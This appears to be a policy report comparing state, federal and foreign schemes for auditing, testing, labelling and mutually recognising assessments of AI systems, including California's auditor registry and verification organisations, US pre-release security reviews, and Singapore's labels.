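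California also requires auditors to describe what they could not assess and any serious gaps in their access. This would help reveal whether a developer withheld information, but the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years. Illinois allows a ban on copying documents, which could conflict with this requirement if a developer wanted one audit to satisfy both states.

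Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, and the auditor may not punish employees who do so. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Attorney General. It can also remove the auditor from the registry after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants instead satisfy the law's rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplication and puts accountants under an experienced disciplinary body, but the trouble with SOC 2 reports suggests that a licence does not guarantee careful work on technology.

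Registered auditors must display their registration number on advertisements. The agency's website will state that registration is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees only the advertisement may well take the official number as a sign of quality, even though an incompetent firm could get one by filling in the forms correctly.

### Independent verification organizations

The other law, SB 813, allows the Government Operations Agency to designate some AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO must have shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative tracking page, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements, its criteria and its procedures for suspending or ending a designation, but sets no date for the first designation.

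An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, measures and methods it intends to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

The agency's procedures for removing an IVO must take into account failure to follow proper standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its honesty or competence. Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance. The report covers the IVO itself, so the legislature would not learn from it which AI systems had done badly.

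No company has to use an IVO. The law does not define a certificate, a pass mark or a label, so an IVO could give one developer a grade and another a 200-page report. Designating an IVO is therefore closer to accrediting an assessor than to certifying an AI system.

| | Illinois: SB 315 | California: AB 1405 | California: SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A compulsory yearly audit | A registry of AI auditors | A designation for expert auditors (IVOs) |
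| Main date | Audits from January 2028 | Registration from January 2029 | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| Who must take part | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Anyone auditing controls needed to comply with California law | Nobody |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | The agency registers it, without an entrance test | The agency designates it |
| Standards for the work | "Generally accepted" standards and best practices | Widely recognised industry standards, if suitable ones exist | Methods the applicant proposes and the agency considers |
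| Payment | From the developer, whatever the result | Reasonable pay for the audit | Market rates, whatever the result |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest in either direction | No tie likely to impair independence, and no auditing of one's own work | No dependence on the assessed company |
| Later employment | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit, but no waiting period after it | No specific rule |
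| Who can remove a bad auditor | Nobody under the Act | The agency, with the accountancy board handling accountants | The agency |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Information about the auditor | The agency's criteria |

Illinois requires audits but has no one to supervise the auditors, while California has a supervisor but does not require audits under these laws. Several California bills had included an audit requirement by July 2026, but none had become law with the requirement intact, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", because the California laws prepare for later requirements.

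### Who should write the tests

The idea of IVOs comes largely from Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government cannot keep up with AI and that companies should not assess their own systems. It proposes that government set standards for outcomes, that licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and that developers choose whether to take part. Fathom reports that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, but Fathom does have a stake in the success of its own idea.

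The version of SB 813 that the committee examined in July came closer to this plan. It would have set up a seven-member commission to publish a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard to identify systems that did substantially better. IVOs would have assessed systems against the advanced standard.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It argued that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber was right that the task is broad, but a commission can hire experts and consult others. The Chamber also represents businesses that might have to meet the resulting standards. The committee suggested adding staff or creating specialist working groups.

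Legislators later dropped the commission and both kinds of standard. The enacted law gives the Government Operations Agency the smaller task of judging assessors and requires it to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers will know a great deal about testing models, but they may also prefer criteria that suit the assessors their employers already use.

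This change undermines Fathom's separation of roles. An applicant now proposes its own measures, subject to the agency's approval, so the tester also writes much of the test. One IVO could test a chatbot with 10,000 hostile questions and another with 200 polite ones, and the law sets no common result that both must look for. The developer chooses which IVO to pay. Competition between credit rating agencies helped banks get the ratings they wanted, though Fathom expects competition between assessors to be a strength.

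The Chamber and three technology trade groups objected to AB 1405 for a different reason. In a letter that the committee quotes, they described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or rules of professional conduct. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and to face consequences for negligence. A registry without such standards could make unqualified firms look official.

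The enacted law's rules on conflicts, reports and removal address part of this. It requires auditors to use widely recognised technical standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This makes it clearer than the Illinois wording does that suitable standards may not exist, but an auditor who finds none can still sell the audit. Waiting for standards also has a drawback, because firms have little reason to develop methods until somebody needs audits. The registry might speed up that development by putting auditors' descriptions of their methods in one place, where rivals and researchers could criticise them.

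*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long worried about AI catastrophes. The Illinois rule on financial interests would not cover such ties, but California's reference to any "other interest or relationship" might, if a tie seemed likely to impair the auditor's judgement. Many of the people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities learned to do so because they feared those abilities, so excluding them all would shrink an already small field. Publishing the tests would let sceptics judge the evaluators' work rather than their beliefs.

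### Legal protection in return for a certificate

In the first version of SB 813, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations for three years at a time. These organizations would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from any that stopped meeting their requirements. Certification would have substantially benefited developers, because if a certified product injured someone or damaged property and the victim sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care.

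The presumption was rebuttable, so the victim could have overturned it with evidence. Suppose a warehouse worker loses a hand because an AI system misdirected a robot. In an ordinary negligence case, he has to show that the developer was careless. With a certificate in place, he would first have had to overcome an official presumption that the developer was careful, even though most of the evidence would be in the developer's files. He would have had no say in choosing the certifier, and might have lost his case because of the certifier's mistake.

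Supporters of such an offer can argue that a voluntary scheme needs some reward, because certification costs money and a careful developer may gain little from it if customers can't tell good certificates from bad. Fathom still lists "legal clarity" as a benefit that companies should earn by taking part. A predictable legal position could also help a small company that follows good practice but couldn't afford a long lawsuit. If the certifier were rigorous, the presumption would usually be correct, and the extra testing might prevent injuries.

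A legal shield makes even a worthless certificate valuable to a developer. Suppose a developer expects injury claims to cost it $50 million a year, and the presumption would cut that by 40 per cent, or $20 million. A strict certifier requires $25 million of safety work a year, and a lenient one requires $2 million. If the safety work has no other benefit to the developer, the strict certificate leaves it $5 million a year worse off than having none, and the lenient one $18 million better off. The developer would choose the lenient certifier, and the strict one would lose business.

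American financial rules had a similar effect on demand for credit ratings. As a safeguard, the original bill would have had the Attorney General set minimum requirements for certifiers' plans and rules on conflicts of interest. This safeguard would have depended on the office's ability to recognise a weak plan for controlling, say, biological risks.

By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a judge or jury can consider it with the other evidence. Because the clause refers to the fact that an audit was performed, a developer might mention the audit but say little about its findings, leaving the victim's lawyer to ask for the report. The clause will have little effect until the agency identifies standards.

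Without the shield, a developer might see an honest audit as a risk. Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in lawsuits and that reports might be "roadmaps for regulators" because they expose weaknesses. It advises developers to consider legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. New York employers already had reason to hide unfavorable audits of their hiring software. A California developer can avoid this risk by not hiring an IVO.

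A narrower protection might reduce this fear without harming victims. For example, the state could lower a developer's fine for a fault that the developer promptly repaired after an auditor found it, while leaving injured people free to sue. The developer would then benefit from an auditor who found faults, and a clean certificate would not help it in court.

### The harms an audit leaves out

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is New York City's law on auditing hiring software, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

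The Illinois Act also has a narrow scope. Suppose a chatbot encourages 60 teenagers to harm themselves, each in a separate conversation. Although more than 50 people are hurt, no single incident reaches the limit, and encouraging self-harm isn't one of the Act's three routes to a catastrophe. The developer could pass its audit with no mention of the problem, then advertise that it had met the country's toughest audit law. The narrow scope does let auditors concentrate on a few extreme dangers, and other laws can deal with the rest. In July, two bills in the California legislature proposed yearly audits of companion chatbots, which would be more likely to catch this harm.

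An Illinois audit does not examine ordinary harms such as bias, addiction or bad medical advice, and readers of the report will need to remember this. The public summary could include this limit in its first lines, but the Act does not require it.

### Federal proposals

Several proposals in Congress would create national rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, is the closest to Fathom's plan. According to the Assembly committee's summary, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict rules, and suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The draft would combine Illinois's compulsory audits with a stronger version of California's supervision,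 and the centre would receive the results directly. In the summary, the developer still hires the IVO, so companies would apparently still choose their own auditors.

Two later proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to the news publication Transformer. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so its assessors could face the same uncertainty as those in Illinois. The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would get their authority from the government, which would employ them, and would not depend on the developer for their next contract. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, almost the reverse of California's original offer.

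Neither bill would override stronger state laws. Illinois has also prepared for a federal system, and could let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules if it required equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports. The state agency would first have to decide that the federal audits were "substantially equivalent", which will be difficult if nobody has settled what the Illinois audits require.

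## Government tests and labels, and their acceptance abroad

A government can test an AI system without certifying it. It can report what the system did under particular conditions without declaring that the system meets any requirement. The United States and the United Kingdom both test the most capable AI models, but neither has set a pass mark for certifying them. Singapore goes further with household devices, issuing graded security labels that several other countries accept.

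### What American officials test

The US government tests models through a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

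The agreements let officials examine models before the public can use them. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see a model's full capabilities.

Suppose a version of a model without safeguards completes 30 of 40 hacking tasks. Customers will use the version with safeguards, which might refuse all 30 of those tasks or only ten, so the result doesn't reliably predict how the product will behave. If a developer truthfully advertises that a model was "tested by the US government before release", customers can conclude that officials had access to it, but not that they were satisfied, because the testing agreements set no standard for the model to meet.

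### The 30-day review

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 added a second route, for models with strong hacking abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, it works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".
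2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days from the model's release to partners, who may have it for some time before the public does, although news reports usually describe the period as running up to public release. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

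When the NSA designates a model as covered, it has found that the model is good at hacking. The designation is not an endorsement, and it is unrelated to biology, bias or child safety.

The order rules out compulsory licensing, but critics think the government has introduced it anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites three events. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for general release. The think tank firmly opposes the president, but OpenAI itself announced the government's request.

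If officials can in practice hold back a model, people may reasonably take its release as approval. That approval would be like a certificate with no stated requirements. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that the government can suspend a developer's main product "under criteria the public has never seen".

### A framework outsiders cannot read

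The administration finished its framework for the 30-day reviews by 1 August and chose not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, which relied on people briefed at the White House, reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that the companies involved had commented on a draft but had to work partly from memory, because officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final version.

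On the same day, 28 organisations asked the president in a letter to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some portions, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that sharing it only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

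Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued to obtain the document. On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 relevant records (60 pages) were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) says they include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

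There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and criminals could learn from them. But these reasons don't justify withholding the name of the office that makes the decision, the definition of a national security risk, or the way a company can contest a mistake, which the government could publish without revealing the tests.

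Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging the reviewers' technical skill and makes favouritism hard to rule out, though it does not reduce the reviewers' skill or legal authority. In *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), O'Brien reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. Even a fair reviewer would have trouble answering this charge, because the evidence of fairness would also be secret.

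CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report from June that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) notes that some people think the closer tie could bring the centre more influence and money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

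The centre still publishes some of its work. On 24 November it asked for comments on the draft methods in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Its website also has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. If the public can read results for Chinese models but not for the latest American ones, it cannot compare them.

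NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's duties, which gives foreign governments a further reason for caution. A European regulator might trust the centre's measurements but still hesitate to accept its verdict on an American company.

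### What a published British test shows

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes test results for named models as new ones appear. An early report, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institute tested jointly with the American centre. The model succeeded 36 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that the testers called apprentice level, compared with 29 per cent for the best earlier model they had tried.

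A reader can conclude that this version could do at least that well on those tasks. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have elicited its best performance. The two institutes also warned against treating their findings as a judgement on whether a model was safe or suitable for release.

Publication gives the British tests an advantage over secret ones, because other researchers can criticise the choice of tasks and a later tester with access to the same version of a system can check the score. But the institute depends on developers for access before release and cannot block a launch, so a developer may publicise a flattering result and ignore a worrying one.

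### Singapore's four levels

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme covers connected devices such as routers, cameras and smart locks. Its label has one to four asterisks, one for each tier of assessment the product has completed. Products must complete the tiers in order. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore sets out the requirements in *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*.

| Level | What the assessment adds | Foreign equivalent that Singapore accepts |
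|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as no common default password, a supply of security updates and a way to report flaws | Compliance with the UK's product security law |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard | Germany's IT Security Label |
| 3 | Secure development practices, and a laboratory's automated search of the software for known weaknesses | Finland's Cybersecurity Label, or South Korea's certificate at Basic level |
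| 4 | A laboratory's attempt to break into the device | None |

Only the upper two levels involve laboratory testing. According to slides published by ITU (2023), the UN's telecommunications agency, 82 per cent of applications were for a single level, apparently the lowest. Most labels at that time therefore probably involved no laboratory test, and shoppers would notice this only if they knew what the asterisks meant.

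Finland agreed to mutual recognition with Singapore in 2021, and Germany did so in 2022, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. South Korea signed in October 2024. In return for Singapore accepting their labels, as shown in the table, Finland accepts Singapore's Level 3 and above, Germany accepts Level 2 and above, and South Korea treats Level 3 and above as equal to its own Basic level. The levels make agreement easier because Singapore can accept a less demanding foreign label without treating it as equal to its own strictest level.

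The terms of recognition can differ in each direction. Since January 2026 the UK has treated any Singapore label as proof of compliance with its product security law, but a product that complies with that law gets only a simplified application for Singapore's Level 1 label, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom*. In 2026 Japan became the fifth country with a recognition arrangement with Singapore, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*.

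Recognition between two countries also does not extend to a third. A manufacturer with a Finnish label can get a Singapore label at Level 3, and Germany accepts Level 3 labels from Singapore. But the manufacturer may not use a Singapore label obtained this way to apply for the German one. Without this rule, Germany would be relying on Finnish assessments without having agreed to, and a product assessed under one weak scheme could get labels in every country linked by these agreements.

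A manufacturer with a foreign label must still apply to Singapore, on a separate form (GoBusiness' *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT through Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*). This takes a little time, but it lets Singapore know which products carry its label and deal with faulty ones itself.

### AI Verify and the difference between mapping and acceptance

Singapore has no such label for AI. Its closest equivalent is AI Verify, a testing framework that the government launched in 2022 and that now belongs to a non-profit foundation. The maker of Sift, the program that ranks job applicants, could download the free software, run tests of fairness and robustness, answer questions about its procedures under 11 principles, and produce a report. AI Verify has no pass mark and comes with a warning that a tested system may still have risks or biases. If the maker runs the tests itself, the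 report is a first-party assessment.

In October 2023 Singapore and NIST published a "crosswalk" that matches the terms and requirements of AI Verify to those of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Both call for companies to evaluate bias, for instance, so Sift's maker could use one set of records for both. Singapore later produced a similar mapping between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001.

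This saves paperwork, but it doesn't commit either country to accept the other's results. Suppose an AI Verify report shows that Sift shortlists 40 per cent of men and 36 per cent of equally qualified women. An American buyer can use the crosswalk to find the part of NIST's framework that covers those figures, but not to judge whether the maker chose a fair sample of applicants or whether a gap of four percentage points is acceptable. NIST couldn't accept the report as a pass, because its framework has no pass mark either.

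The AI Verify Foundation moved closer to independent assessment with its Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers found that they had to work out what mattered for each application, since a hospital's tool for summarising records and an airline's chatbot can fail in different ways. They also found that suitable test data rarely existed in advance. The pilot gave the firms practice, but it also showed why two countries would struggle to agree on what an AI test result means, since testing an AI application is much harder than checking a camera for a default password.

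### What recognition requires

For one country to accept another's verdict on Sift, the two would need to settle four matters:

1. **Comparable criteria.** If Singapore tests for age bias and France only for sex bias, a French certificate can't replace a Singaporean one. The countries need not use identical rules, but they must know where the rules differ. Officials in Illinois will face the same problem if they have to compare federal audits with their own.
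2. **Competent assessors.** Each country needs evidence that the other's testers can find the faults that matter, such as results from test systems with planted faults.
3. **Peer review.** Experts from one country watch the other's assessors at work and return every few years, because good staff leave and standards slip.
4. **A way to withdraw.** A country must be able to suspend an assessor, or stop accepting certificates for one kind of product, without abandoning the whole agreement.

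Most of these difficulties have already arisen in the Common Criteria, the international scheme for testing the security of computer products. About 30 countries belong to its recognition arrangement, but only some issue certificates, and the rest just accept them. Before members accept certificates from a new issuing country, their experts observe it evaluating real products. Members also re-examine one another periodically.

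Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven levels. But manufacturers often wrote their own security claims, so two firewalls could reach the same level after tests against different threats. Under the arrangement that members ratified that September, they normally recognise certificates up to the second level, and higher ones only when the evaluation follows detailed requirements that experts from several countries have written for that kind of product. A smaller group of European countries continued to accept higher levels among themselves because they knew one another's laboratories better.

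The equivalent for AI would be to recognise a test for one well-understood fault, such as a customer-service agent revealing other people's addresses, long before recognising a certificate of general safety.

### The parts of a treaty that never worked

The European Community and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998. Each side kept its own rules and agreed to accept tests by the other's assessors against those rules, so a laboratory in Ohio could check a radio against European requirements. The agreement covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, recreational boats, electrical safety, medical devices and the manufacture of medicines.

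The arrangements for telecommunications and interference worked, but those for electrical safety and medical devices never came into operation. An agreement between governments does not by itself convince the officials who will be blamed for a fire. In electrical safety, the American workplace regulator, OSHA, already had its own procedure for approving laboratories and kept it after the treaty was signed.

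The part on medicines also failed at first, but the two sides made it work almost 20 years later. American inspectors had been inspecting European drug factories that European inspectors had already inspected. From 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed how European countries audited one another's inspectorates, and then assessed the inspectorates country by country. It accepted the first eight in November 2017 and had accepted all 28 by July 2019. The FDA would probably have accepted none if it had been required to accept all 28 at once.

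### Accreditors, foreign assessors and joint tests

Some of these arrangements already exist for private certificates. National accreditors, such as UKAS in Britain, also examine one another. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has organised this since January 2026, when it replaced two international networks, IAF for certifiers and ILAC for laboratories. A team from other countries' accreditors visits each member and watches its staff at work. If the team is satisfied, the other members treat that member's accreditations as equivalent to their own.

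This would help a supermarket in Manchester that received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certifier accredited in the Netherlands. But the network's members cannot bind a government, so a regulator may still insist on a local test.

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets a body outside the EU do the work of a notified body, but only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The 1998 agreement does not qualify American laboratories, because AI systems are not among the six fields it covers. The EU might welcome foreign help because so few European assessors are ready, but it would be negotiating about standards that its own committees have not finished.

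National AI institutes are first trying to establish whether they can get the same results when they test the same model. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise led by Singapore compared models' safeguards in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes found that humans needed to check the work of the AI programs used to score the answers.

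These exercises compare AI test results between institutes, much as chemistry laboratories compare theirs. If two institutes test the same model and report 36 and 52 per cent, neither government should rely on the other's figure until it knows why they differ. Close agreement would show only that the institutes measure alike, and the governments would still have to agree on how high a score is too high.

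Joint tests also require governments to share models. Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it is unclear whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. If it does, an ally might have to choose between relying on a secret American review and waiting until the model is publicly available.

### Does the weakest member set the standard?

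The usual worry about mutual recognition is that every member ends up with the standards of the laxest one. How far this happens depends on where companies apply. In a made-up example, ten countries accept one another's certificates. Nine of them catch 95 per cent of faulty products, and the tenth catches only 60 per cent. If 100 companies with faulty products apply, ten in each country, eight or nine of the products get through and can be sold in all ten countries. If all 100 apply in the tenth country, 40 get through.

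A Slovakian notified body was willing to approve a fake hip, which shows that there is a real danger of companies seeking out lenient countries. A maker of AI systems could do this more easily than a hip manufacturer because it has no factory to move. Limiting each company to its home country's assessors would help, as would Singapore's rule against passing a recognised label on to a third country.

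A country that does not recognize foreign tests will often have no test at all. Few countries could build a laboratory able to examine a frontier model, and a developer might refuse to give early access to 40 governments, each with its own security arrangements. Repeating the same test in ten countries also takes up the time of experts who could be looking for other faults. In the medicines agreement, recognition did not lower the FDA's standards to those of the weakest European inspectorate, because each inspectorate had to satisfy the FDA before the FDA recognized it.

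Removing a member whose work has declined is harder. Doing so would offend an ally and disrupt trade, so ministers will be tempted to wait for a disaster. Suspending one laboratory is much easier than suspending a country, and ministers could make the decision less political by retesting a random sample of imported products and agreeing in advance on the failure rate at which an assessor is suspended.
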